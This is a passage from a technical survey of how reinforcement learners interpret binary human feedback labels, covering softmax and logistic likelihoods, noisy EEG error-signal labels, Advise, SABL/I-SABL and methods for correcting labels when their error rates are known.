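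Under the softmax likelihood, two equally good actions therefore each have at most an even chance of a good label, whatever the temperature. In an open grid with the target diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are usually right, and a careful trainer marks both good every time. The probability of ten such labels in a row under this likelihood is at most 1 in 1,024.

A good label on one of the moves also lowers the estimated value of the other (the −0.42 in the top row of the table). If the trainer happens to see and label only one of them, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their estimated values grows, and only the prior limits that gap.

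Unequal numbers of labels cause a related problem. Suppose a state has two actions, and the trainer gives nine good labels to the first and one good label to the second. The likelihood is π⁹(1 − π), where π is the probability of the first action. It is highest at π = 0.9, which implies a difference in Q-values of α ln 9, or about 2.2α. Cui and Niekum do not report this calculation, but it follows from their formula.

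The trainer never called either action bad, yet the fitted model gives a 90% probability that the next label on the second action will be bad. The likelihood would be the same if the trainer had labelled only the first action, nine times good and once bad, so approving both actions leads to the same conclusion as criticizing one of them.

The formula was built for demonstrations, where taking one action nine times out of ten suggests that the demonstrator prefers it. With labels, the agent decides which actions the trainer sees. If it takes the first of two actions 90% of the time and the trainer approves of everything, the fitted probabilities will on average match how often the agent takes each action. If the two actions are equally good, preferring one does no harm in that state. But the learner has to infer a false difference in reward to explain the preference, and features that states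 share can spread this error to other states. If the second action is better and both are good enough to earn approval, the agent learns to prefer the worse one.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied the general form of this mistake, where a learner is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts without noticing a cheaper packet, and a robot concludes that the shopper likes paying more. They simulated demonstrations in four gridworlds containing lava and measured how much reward the robot lost by making wrong assumptions about the options. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake they tried. The average loss reached 2.06 when the robot assumed the person had a better option that wasn't available and also overlooked some that were, with individual losses as high as 24.7. The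 average was 0.23 when the robot only assumed too many options. These numbers don't transfer to labels, but they suggest that the error may go unnoticed in most tasks and be serious in a few.

### Treating the good actions as a set

Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, had already proposed a way to handle equally good actions. They assume that in each state the person has in mind a set of acceptable actions, and they ask only that the agent's policy choose something from this set. Labels give partial evidence about which actions belong to it. If the labels contain no errors and each unlabelled action has an even chance of belonging, the expected probability that the agent chooses an acceptable action is

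(1 + π(G) − π(B))/2,

where π(G) is the combined probability of the actions marked good and π(B) that of the actions marked bad.

Good labels on two equal actions no longer compete, because only the actions' total probability matters. In the example where one action has nine good labels and the other has one, π(G) is 1 however the agent divides its choices between them, so the labels create no gap. But a set doesn't record how many times an action was labeled, so an action with nine good labels and one bad label doesn't clearly belong in either set.

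Judah and colleagues tested this in Wargus, a strategy game in which the agent commanded five soldiers against five enemies. Players could pause a battle, scroll back through it and label any available action, including ones the agent had not taken. In one comparison, the best policy trained with half of one player's 33 labels and 100 episodes of practice scored about +99, while practice alone reached −79. The game supplied rewards in both cases, and the method used the labels to adjust the policy directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether this interpretation would recover a good reward function.

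### A threshold for each state

Another solution is to model the choice that the trainer actually makes, which is between two labels. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret a good label as a preference for what the robot did over what the person expected, and a bad label as the reverse. They state this for whole trajectories and note that a version of their model can use actions and Q-values instead. Applied to single actions, it gives

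P(good | s, a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(s, a) − c(s))/α)),

where the threshold c(s) is the value of the action the person expected. This is a logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half where Q(s, a) = c(s). With Q-values of (1, 1, 0), a threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the probabilities of a good label are 0.993, 0.993 and 0.007, so a trainer can approve both good actions nearly every time.

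The softmax likelihood has the same form, but its threshold is fixed at the soft value of all the other actions, α log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α), summed over b ≠ a. If another action is equally good, this threshold is at least Q(s, a), so the probability of a good label can't exceed one half.

If p is the logistic probability of a good label, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to Q(s, a) is (1 − p)/α after a good label and −p/α after a bad one. These match the softmax derivatives with p in place of π(a|s), except that a label no longer directly affects the Q-values of the other actions in the state. With nine good labels on one action and one on another, the likelihood keeps rising as both Q-values move further above the threshold c(s). A prior can restore some effect of the counts. With α = 1 and a standard normal prior on Q(s, a) − c(s), the most probable values of this difference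 are 1.56 for the first action and 0.40 for the second. At these values, the next label on either action is still more likely to be good than bad.

The main drawback is that the learner doesn't know the threshold, and one threshold for the whole task is not enough. In the maze with γ = 0.9, a step away from the target when the agent is three squares away has a Q-value of 0.66, and so does a step towards it from five squares away. A careful trainer would call the first step bad and the second good, so the threshold has to vary from state to state.

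Giving every state its own threshold can nearly double the number of unknowns when the reward also has one value per state. It also makes labels ambiguous, because a run of good labels in one state may mean that the actions were good or that the trainer expected little. The probability of a label depends only on the difference between Q(s, a) and c(s), so the learner needs both good and bad labels in a state, or an assumption linking the thresholds, to distinguish these explanations. MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog experiment suggests that trainers' expectations also change with the agent's past behaviour. A threshold that shifts over time could represent this, but would add more unknowns.

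Each label also provides less information. With a reliable trainer, the softmax likelihood treats a good label as evidence that the action beats every alternative, while the logistic model compares it only with the threshold. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who still use the softmax model for demonstrations, compared demonstrations with three kinds of feedback that each choose between two options, such as stopping a robot or letting it continue. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each demonstration implied that the action was at least as good as all the others in its state. With unlimited queries, comparisons between pairs of trajectories ruled out more than demonstrations did. Larian and colleagues did not test good-or-bad labels, which under the logistic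 model are comparisons with an expected action that the learner never sees.

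## Learning a soft Q-function and a reward from brain-signal labels

Cui and Niekum tested their label model only with simulated trainers. Xu and colleagues applied the same two probabilities to labels from people, which they read from brain activity instead of key presses. Each person silently watched an agent play a game while electrodes in a cap recorded voltages on the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). When a person notices an error, the recording shows a brief deflection called the error-related potential (ErrP). Xu and colleagues counted a move as bad if an ErrP followed it and as good otherwise.

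An earlier version of their paper, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), explains that they chose brain signals because pressing buttons or speaking burdens the person, and because explicit feedback may be difficult or impossible in some settings, such as rehabilitation. The drawback is that the software can misread the signal, which adds to the labels that are wrong because the person misjudged the move.

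### Decoding the signals

The decoder takes about a second of signal around each move, measures how the voltages at different electrodes vary together, and computes an error score. If the score passes a threshold, the decoder labels the move bad. Xu's co-author Agarwal (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Brain-Computer Interfaces and Machine Learning Algorithms*, reports how well this worked with six people on the maze and two simpler games, Catch and Wobble. His main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong move gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average AUC was 0.89 for the maze, 0.83 for Catch and 0.77 for Wobble.

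At the chosen threshold, the maze decoder labeled 83% of the wrong moves as bad and 77% of the right moves as good. In most recordings, 20% of the agent's moves were wrong. At that rate, 100 moves would produce about 17 correct bad labels and 18 false ones, so more than half of the bad labels would be wrong even though the decoder labels nearly 80% of all moves correctly.

Training the decoder also requires examples for which someone knows the right move. In a new game the right move may be unknown, so Agarwal trained an improved decoder on Catch and Wobble and tested it on the maze. Its accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 84.4% when he trained it on the maze. For one of the six people it was 54.9%, barely better than chance. A workshop poster by Agarwal, Xu and colleagues, *Playing Games with Implicit Human Feedback*, reports a more encouraging AUC of 0.91 for a decoder trained on Catch and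 tested on the maze.

### From labels to a reward

The agent needs something to do while the person watches. Xu and colleagues generate its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many simulated games and records how each move turned out. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. In each state, the search picks the move with the highest value of

average result + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a)),

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state and N(s, a) the number of times it has tried the move. The second term favours moves it has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. The person sees only the first few trajectories, which contain bad moves as well as good ones. According to Xu and colleagues, the search does not need to know the solution in advance. Agarwal, however, writes that an expert human helped design the trajectories.

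Xu and colleagues then use the softmax likelihood to fit a neural network, which outputs Q(s, a), to the decoded labels. Rearranging the Bellman equation would turn the fitted Q-values into rewards, but the labels don't determine how much higher or lower the Q-values in one state should be than those in the next state.

Suppose that in each of two neighbouring maze squares, the labels make a step towards the target worth 1 more than a step away. The network might assign these steps values of 0 and −1 in the farther square and 5 and 4 in the nearer one. With γ = 0.9, moving from the farther square to the nearer one then earns 0 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.5, and moving back earns 4 − 0.9 × 0 = 4. A planner that looked far enough ahead would still walk to the target, because later rewards make up for the loss. But an agent learning by trial and error would at first lose reward when it moved towards the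 target and gain reward when it moved away.

Xu and colleagues correct this with a second function, t(s), that shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount and so leaves the best policy unchanged. Setting t(s) = −5 in the nearer square changes the two rewards to 0 and −1. The learned reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) + t(s) − γ max [Q(s′, a′) + t(s′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. To fit t(s), they minimize the sum of the absolute values of these rewards over the labelled trajectories and a further set of randomly sampled moves. The random moves need no labels, because they only show the function which states follow which. Minimizing absolute values tends to leave many rewards close to zero and a few large ones.

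The agent trains on the game's own reward plus the learned reward multiplied by a weight, w(e) = 3 exp(−e/80), where e is the number of episodes (games) played. The weight falls from 3 to 1.1 after 80 episodes and to about 0.25 after 200. Wrong labels can mislead the agent early in training, but they lose influence as it collects more of the game's reward. A learned reward based on wrong labels can also change which policy is best overall, and Agarwal and colleagues list preserving the best policy as future work.

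The maximum in the reward formula doesn't match the model that produced the Q-values. The soft Bellman equation would subtract γV(s′), and with four moves the soft value V(s′) exceeds the maximum by up to α log 4, or about 1.39α. The gap is close to zero when one move is clearly best and at least 0.69α when two tie for best. With γ = 0.9, the formula therefore overstates the reward for entering a square with two tied best moves by at least 0.62α relative to the model.

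A practical reason to use the maximum is that an agent maximizing ordinary discounted reward, without a bonus for randomness, would learn exactly the fitted Q-values if it trained on the learned reward alone. It would then prefer the moves that the labels favour. The formula makes sense as a training signal, but using it to estimate what the person wants is inconsistent with the assumption that the person's judgments follow a soft-optimal policy.

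### Summed probabilities and summed logarithms

Xu and colleagues write that they fit Q by maximizing the log-likelihood of the labels. That would mean maximizing

Σ log π(a|s) over the good labels + Σ log(1 − π(a|s)) over the bad ones.

The formula in their algorithm has no logarithms:

Σ π(a|s) over the good labels + Σ (1 − π(a|s)) over the bad ones.

Agarwal's thesis describes the step as maximum likelihood but doesn't give the objective. Neither text specifies which version the code used, and wrong labels affect the two versions very differently.

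Suppose a state has two actions and the trainer has labelled the first one good eight times and bad twice. The log-likelihood is 8 log π + 2 log(1 − π), which is highest at π = 0.8. The sum of probabilities is 8π + 2(1 − π) = 2 + 6π, which is highest at π = 1. Under the log-likelihood, the two bad labels count as evidence that the action is only somewhat better than the alternative, whereas maximizing the sum puts all the probability on the action that most labels favour.

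Following the majority makes the sum robust to random flips. If each label is wrong with probability ε, an action whose correct label is good contributes on average

(1 − ε)π + ε(1 − π) = (1 − 2ε)π + ε,

and one whose correct label is bad contributes (1 − 2ε)(1 − π) + ε. Over n labels, the expected sum is therefore (1 − 2ε) times the sum for perfect labels, plus nε. Neither the factor nor the constant depends on Q. As long as ε is below one half, the Q-values that maximize the expected sum are the same with and without the flips.

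Ghosh and colleagues derived general results of this kind in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). A loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. Maximizing the sum of probabilities is the same as minimizing a loss of 1 − π for each good label and π for each bad one, and these two losses always add up to 1. A loss is called symmetric if its total over all possible labels is constant. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) gives the limit on the noise a symmetric loss can tolerate as (k − 1)/k for k possible labels, which is one half for good and bad labels. The logarithmic loss isn't symmetric, and Ghosh and colleagues found that it was sensitive to wrong labels.

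These results assume that all labels are equally likely to be wrong. The maze decoder missed 17% of the wrong moves and flagged 23% of the right ones as wrong, and its accuracy also varied from move to move. With these average rates, a right move would get a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.23 = 0.54 in the expected sum, and a wrong move would get 0.66. If every state-action pair had its own Q-value, the sum would still favour a right move in any state where the agent had tried one. If a network shared parameters between states, training would put somewhat more weight on avoiding wrong moves than on choosing right ones. With a few hundred labels, the actual sum can also differ from the expected one by chance.

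The derivatives with respect to an action's Q-value explain this robustness for a single label. For the log-likelihood, the derivative is (1 − π)/α if the label is good and −π/α if it is bad. For the sum, these become π(1 − π)/α and −π(1 − π)/α. If the model gives an action a probability of 0.99 and the label is bad, the derivative is −0.99/α for the log-likelihood but only about −0.01/α for the sum, so under the sum a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction has almost no effect.

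That is a disadvantage when the model is wrong, because correct labels can't easily reverse a confident mistake. Ghosh and colleagues describe the same problem for mean absolute error, the equivalent loss in ordinary classification. Its gradient can quickly shrink towards zero, which slows training. A network that starts with probabilities near 0.25 for each of four moves avoids the most severe slowdown, since a good label then has a derivative of 0.19/α, compared with 0.75/α under the log-likelihood.

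The sum also makes the problem with equally good actions worse. In the earlier example, the trainer approved one action nine times and the other once, and maximizing the log-likelihood gave the first a probability of 0.9. If π is the probability of the first action, the sum is 9π + (1 − π) = 1 + 8π, which is highest when π = 1. This would require an infinite difference in Q-values, so in practice the difference depends on when training stops. The next step calculates the rewards from these Q-values, so the size of the rewards is arbitrary too.

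The choice of objective matters more with a neural network, which may have enough capacity to memorize the wrong labels. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which deep networks fitted completely random labels. The log-likelihood encourages memorization because the penalty for a label is almost unlimited when its predicted probability is near zero. In the sum, the penalty for each label is at most 1. The 2026 paper also gives a general method for making other losses symmetric, including a family that moves smoothly between mean absolute error and a simpler convex loss. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* describes a different compromise, mixing a robust loss with the logarithmic one so that the network still learns enough from correct labels.

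### How much faster the agent learned

Xu and colleagues counted how many episodes the agent needed before it won 32 in a row. They compared three conditions: no human feedback, feedback on every move during training ("full access"), and their own method, which collects all its labels before training starts. Under full access, the agent loses 0.75 points whenever the decoder detects an ErrP. The labels act as rewards but never add points, so the agent can't gain from pacing back and forth.

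Agarwal gives the averages for five people:

| Feedback | Labels per person | Episodes needed | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 275 | – |
| Full access | 2,070 | 142 | 1.94 |
| 10 labelled trajectories | about 250 (estimate) | 123 | 2.25 |
| 20 labelled trajectories | 506 | 89 | 3.28 |

Xu and colleagues summarize their method as 2.25 times faster with 75.56% fewer labels, but the speed-up is for 10 trajectories, while the saving in labels, from 2,070 to 506, is for 20. This summary understates the method, since 20 trajectories gave a larger speed-up and 10 would have saved more labels. Agarwal and colleagues' poster also gives 2.25 as the speed-up for full access, where the thesis gives 1.94. Dividing the averages in the last row gives 3.09 instead of 3.28.

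The saving matters to the person watching. At 1.5 seconds per move, 2,070 labels take about 52 minutes and 506 take about 13.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain because the agent's performance without feedback varied between experiments. In a separate test on the same maze with the same type of learning algorithm, the agent without feedback needed 171 episodes instead of 275. Compared with 171 episodes, 10 trajectories would make training 1.4 times faster and 20 trajectories 1.9 times faster. The episode counts also seem to leave out the tree search and random moves that the method uses before training. Both give it information about the maze that the agent without feedback lacks. Testing an agent with the same trajectories and random moves but no labels would show how much of the gain comes from the person's feedback.

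The separate test measured how accurate the labels need to be. Agarwal replaced the person with a program that gave correct labels at a chosen rate, and used full access. The agent needed 129 episodes with 68% accuracy and 102 with 80%. Below 65%, it learned more slowly than it did without feedback. This is a problem for people whose signals are hard to decode. For one person, a decoder trained on other games was right 54.9% of the time. The test did not include the method that fits a Q-function, so it doesn't show whether that method tolerates more errors.

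Xu and colleagues examined robustness by comparing their method with a plain classifier, a network that predicts the labels directly without assuming a soft-optimal policy. They used data from subjects 02 and 07 and write that their method did better "in some cases". Among the twelve people for whom they list decoding accuracy, subject 07 had the most accurate labels overall, and subject 02 was at or above the average. A robust method would be most useful for someone like subject 08, for whom the decoder was right only about 58% of the time.

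They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without t(s), the agent learned more slowly in every case they tried, which fits the example in which arbitrary differences between squares penalized progress. Replacing the fading weight with a constant weight of 1 made training less stable, but the lack of fading may not be the cause, because the normal weight also starts three times as high. With 20 trajectories, the agent mastered the maze after an average of 89 episodes, when w(e) was still about 1, so the learned reward had not yet faded away.

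The maze was an easy test in two other ways. It had at most 400 state-action pairs, and 20 trajectories produced about 500 labels, so the network may not have had to generalize much to moves that nobody had judged. Agarwal also mentions only one square with two equally good moves. Decoding accuracy there was close to chance because the decoder's answer key had no single right move. The softmax likelihood handles such squares badly, and they would be more common in an open grid.

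The agent also received the game's own reward throughout. The results are therefore evidence that noisy brain signals can help an agent learn a small maze sooner when the game's reward already indicates whether it has won. They don't show that an agent could learn the task from the labels alone, as it would have to if no one had written a reward function.

### Using the decoder's confidence

A decoder produces a score before it produces a label, and reducing the score to good or bad discards information. Agarwal used some of this information by dropping moves that his improved decoder labeled with low confidence. This raised average accuracy across the three games from 73.7% to 79.5% but removed about 28% of the labels.

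*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) both argue that treating ErrPs as binary signals wastes the probabilistic information in the recordings. They add that many earlier systems are hard to use widely because they need a calibration session for every user.

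Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, kept the decoder's probability in the reward. Their decoder estimates the probability p that a person would see the latest action as an error, and the agent receives an extra reward of 0.5 − p, multiplied by a fixed weight. Before weighting, this reward is −0.5 when p is 1, zero when p is 0.5, and +0.5 when p is 0. To avoid calibration, they trained each person's decoder on recordings from eleven other people.

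The task was also harder than a maze. A simulated seven-joint robot arm had to reach an object among obstacles and carry it to a goal. The arm trained for 250,000 time steps, and its ordinary reward covered only success and collisions. The brain recordings came from a public dataset of twelve people observing robot actions, rather than from people watching this arm learn.

| Weight on brain feedback | Success rate (± spread) |
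|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 ± 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that moderate feedback reliably speeds up learning. They repeated the training five times for each of the twelve people at a weight of 0.3 and report faster learning than without feedback for nearly all of them. The success rates are weaker evidence, because their spreads are larger than the differences between weights and even the best setting failed in most attempts. They also chose the weight of 0.3 because it had performed best, so its advantage would probably be smaller in a new experiment.

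At a weight of 0.5, the arm succeeded least often and had the fewest collisions on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong, noisy feedback made the arm too cautious. Alternatively, because an action that looks harmless earns a positive reward at every step, the arm may have fallen into a positive circuit, collecting reward by moving safely without finishing the task.

The decoder's probability could also be used to fit a Q-function. With the sum of probabilities as the objective, a move would contribute

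(1 − p)π + p(1 − π) = p + 2(0.5 − p)π.

Kim and colleagues use the factor 0.5 − p as a reward, but here it only determines how strongly the move counts as evidence about Q. If p is 0.5, the move has no effect. The corresponding log-likelihood, (1 − p) log π + p log(1 − π), would pull π towards one half even when the signal carried no information. With four moves to choose from, that would raise the estimated value of an action about which nothing is known.

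## The label as a right answer that is sometimes wrong

The third interpretation assumes that every action is either right or wrong. A trainer labels a right action good with probability 1 − ε and a wrong action good with probability ε, the flip rate. If two moves from a maze square are equally good, both are right, and the trainer can approve both nearly every time, which the softmax likelihood does not allow. The drawback is that a slightly wasteful move and a disastrous one have the same chance of being labeled good by mistake.

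### Counting good and bad labels

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses this model in an algorithm called Advise. The algorithm assumes that the trainer knows the right answer and that noise sometimes reverses the label before it reaches the agent. The probability that a label is correct is called its consistency, C, and equals 1 − ε.

Suppose an action has g good labels and b bad ones. The probability of this record is C^g (1 − C)^b if the action is right and (1 − C)^g C^b if it is wrong. If both were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

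P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d), where d = g − b.

Each good label multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each bad label divides them by the same factor. With C = 0.8, the factor is 4, and one good label makes the probability that the action is right 0.8, while three make it about 0.985.

Only the difference between the numbers of good and bad labels matters. Ten good labels and seven bad ones also give 0.985. A trainer who is correct 80% of the time would rarely produce such an even split, which suggests that C is lower than 0.8, but the formula takes C as given. The formula also starts from even odds. If only one of four moves is right, the starting probability should be 0.25, and three good labels raise it to about 0.955.

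Using a single value of C also assumes that trainers make mistakes equally often on right and wrong actions. In Xu and colleagues' maze, the brain-signal decoder labelled 77% of right moves and 17% of wrong moves as good. With those rates, a good label should multiply the odds that a move is right by about 4.5, while a bad label should divide them by about 3.6.

For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues added the assumption that each state has exactly one right action. The probability of choosing action a is then proportional to

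(C/(1 − C))^d(s, a),

where d(s, a) is that action's count of good labels minus bad ones. This is the soft-optimal formula with d(s, a) in place of the Q-value and a temperature of 1/log(C/(1 − C)), or about 0.72 when C = 0.8. Griffith and colleagues present Advise as a method that does not convert labels into rewards or values. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting the labels does essentially that, and the algebra supports the reviewer.

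The added assumption brings back the problem with equally good actions. In the earlier example, a trainer approved one action nine times and another once. If several actions can be right, Advise gives the first a probability of more than 0.9999 and the second 0.8, so both look acceptable. If only one can be right, the first becomes 65,536 times as likely as the second, compared with nine times under the softmax likelihood.

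### How Advise performed with unreliable labels

An agent using Advise also learns from the game's reward. It multiplies the action probabilities from its own experience by those from the labels, then rescales the results to add up to one. If experience gives two moves probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the labels give them 0.8 and 0.2, the combined probabilities are about 0.63 and 0.37.

Griffith and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man on a 5 by 5 grid and Frogger on a 4 by 4 grid. A program generated the labels from a list of right actions that a person had prepared. Where several actions were equally good, they subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one, so the tests contained no ties. They compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into numbers, and scored all four on a scale where 0 means no improvement over learning from the game's reward alone.

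When the program labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.58 and 0.16 for the best alternative. When it labelled half the actions and was correct 80% of the time, Advise beat the best alternative in Frogger, 0.22 to 0.09, but lost to it in Pac-Man, 0.13 to 0.25. Two further conditions used rare but correct labels and frequent labels that were only 55% correct, but the paper's table gives contradictory headings for them. According to the text, the unreliable labels caused the worst failures, reducing one alternative's score to −2.87 while Advise stayed close to 0.

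One of the alternatives added the labels to the game's reward, and its agent sometimes got stuck in endless loops, the positive circuits that Knox and Stone described. In Frogger, the researchers had to shrink the rewards from the labels to prevent this. In Pac-Man, the ghost broke up the loops by chasing the agent.

Advise needs a value for C, so Griffith and colleagues also tested wrong values. When the true consistency was 0.8, an assumed value of 0.55 made the labels almost useless, because each label changed the odds by a factor of only 1.2. An assumed value of 1.0 sped up learning in both games. At that setting the agent follows the majority of labels on each action, which works when labels are plentiful and mostly correct. The researchers warn that overestimating C can produce a worse policy when labels are rare.

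Advise produces a policy but no reward function. It keeps a separate count for every state-action pair, so a label on one action has no effect on similar actions in other states. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that treats the correct label as a hidden variable. In simulation, this method matched or outperformed the alternatives on average across several settings.

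### When the trainer gives no label

Advise learns nothing from an action that the trainer doesn't label. But some trainers praise right actions and stay silent after wrong ones, so their silence is evidence of a mistake. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, modelled this with two more parameters. A trainer who thinks an action is right withholds praise with probability μ₊, and one who thinks it is wrong withholds blame with probability μ₋. The trainer misjudges the action with probability ε, which gives these probabilities:

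| Trainer's response | If the action is right | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good label | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Bad label | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| No label | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the trainer withholds praise 10% of the time (μ₊ = 0.1) and blame 90% of the time (μ₋ = 0.9). The probability of silence is then 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one, so silence divides the odds that the action is right by about 6. A good label multiplies those odds by 19, so two silences outweigh one good label. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions and carries no information about which occurred.

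Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) applies this table when the strategy (the values of μ₊ and μ₋) is known. In each state, it starts by treating every action as equally likely to be the right one. After each response, it multiplies each action's probability by the matching entry in the table, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If the trainer responds more than once to an action, SABL counts only the last response, so the trainer can correct a mistake.

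The second algorithm, Inferring SABL (I-SABL), works out the strategy during training:

1. It starts with a guess about the right action in each state.
2. It considers all values of μ₊ and μ₋ between 0 and 1, and weights each pair by how well it explains the trainer's responses so far if the guess is correct.
3. It scores each action in a state as w × (good labels − bad labels) + v × (times without a label). The weights w and v come from the previous step, and v is negative if silence probably means a mistake.
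4. It makes the highest-scoring action in each state its new guess, and repeats the process until the guess stops changing.

This works because labels soon make the right action clear in some states. If the trainer is often silent after wrong actions in those states, I-SABL can treat silence in other states as evidence that the action was wrong. For a trainer with the probabilities in the example, a good label would add about 2.9 to an action's score and silence would subtract 1.8.

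### What trainers did

Loftin and colleagues recruited volunteers to train an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so nobody had to plan ahead. Volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they decided when to stop.

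In the first study, 71 of 126 volunteers finished training at least one dog. The researchers compared SABL with two algorithms that averaged rewards of +1 and −1. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as a reward of zero. SABL learned the right move for all twelve points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two.

SABL assumed equal μ₊ and μ₋ in this study, so it learned nothing from silence. Its advantage may have come from how it handled repeated responses. The averaging algorithms added up every key press after an action, so three mistaken rewards in a row took several punishments to cancel.

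The second study compared I-SABL with SABL, and 26 of 43 volunteers finished at least one session. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. SABL did worse than in the first study, probably because more of the volunteers had trained dogs. Those volunteers tended to withhold punishment, and SABL learned nothing when they gave no feedback.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, analysed the trainers' behaviour in more detail and added experiments on Mechanical Turk. They classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right moves and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the wrong ones. The last column below combines their first three Mechanical Turk experiments, in which the agent appeared as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

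| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels both right and wrong moves | 93 | 446 |
| Mostly labels right moves | 125 | 59 |
| Mostly labels wrong moves | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely labels either | 3 | 10 |

More than half of the volunteer sessions followed the pattern in which silence means a mistake, but only about 11% of the Mechanical Turk sessions did. The volunteer studies recruited dog trainers, so I-SABL would probably help less with a typical person than those studies suggest. In simulations, I-SABL performed about as well as SABL when the trainer labelled nearly everything, so inferring the strategy seems to do little harm even when it isn't needed.

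Assuming that a trainer keeps one strategy is also a simplification. In about 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer changed strategy halfway through, most often from only praising to also punishing. Trainers who made this change often stayed silent after wrong moves before it, but rarely did afterwards.

About 8.5% of the volunteers' labels were wrong, as were 3.4% of those in the first Mechanical Turk experiment. These rates are much lower than the failure rates in Xu and colleagues' maze, partly because they exclude moves that nobody labelled. The task was also easier, since the right direction was the side the rat came from. A flip rate measured on one task is therefore a poor estimate of the flip rate on another.

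### From right actions to a reward

With the rats, SABL and I-SABL learned a policy directly. For a task that requires planning, Loftin and colleagues gave the algorithms a list of possible reward functions. The task was a 15-by-15 grid with 48 possible goals and two types of obstacle, each of which the trainer might or might not want the agent to avoid. Each of the 192 resulting candidates gave a reward of 1 at its goal and −100 at any forbidden obstacle. The researchers computed the optimal policy for every candidate, and the algorithms then searched for the candidate whose policy best explained the trainer's labels and silences.

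This is Bayesian IRL, except that the probability of a good label depends only on whether the candidate reward function's optimal policy takes action a, instead of being π(a|s). One label can change the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 when ε = 0.05, while the softmax likelihood puts no limit on this factor.

A simulated trainer provided the responses, with ε = 0.05. The table gives the average number of steps before the algorithm identified the intended policy.

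| Trainer's strategy | I-SABL | SABL assuming labels for both | SABL assuming mostly praise | SABL assuming mostly blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels both | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly praise | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mostly blame | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time when the trainer mostly praised or mostly blamed. Misreading silence was worse, because the algorithm took silence after a mistake as praise, or silence after a correct action as blame. When the trainer mostly blamed, I-SABL needed only about 15 labels, because it counted the increasingly frequent silences as approval.

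The method uses the labels only to choose a reward function from a list, which already sets the function's size and shape. Loftin and colleagues left learning without such a list to future work.

### Correcting labels with known error rates

If the error rates are known, an algorithm can also correct the labels themselves and pass them to an ordinary learning method. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, developed this approach for rewards that a faulty sensor or an attacker has changed. Let e₊ be the probability that a correct "good" arrives as "bad", and e₋ the probability that a correct "bad" arrives as "good". For correct values of +1 and −1, the algorithm replaces

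a good label with (1 − e₋ + e₊)/(1 − e₊ − e₋), and
a bad label with −(1 + e₋ − e₊)/(1 − e₊ − e₋).

If both rates are 30%, the labels become +2.5 and −2.5. The average label for a right action is then 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 1, which is the correct value. However, the correction raises the variance from 0.84 to 5.25.

When the two rates are equal, the correction multiplies every label by the same number. This doesn't change the best policy if the labels are the only reward, but it can if the agent adds them to another reward. With unequal rates, the correction also shifts the labels, and the shift can prevent positive circuits. In the earlier pacing planner example, the trainer marked one in four steps back as good, so e₊ = 0 and e₋ = 0.25. The correction leaves a good label at +1 and changes a bad one to about −1.67. A step back now averages 0.75 × (−1.67) + 0.25 × 1 = −1, and the planner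 walks to the goal.

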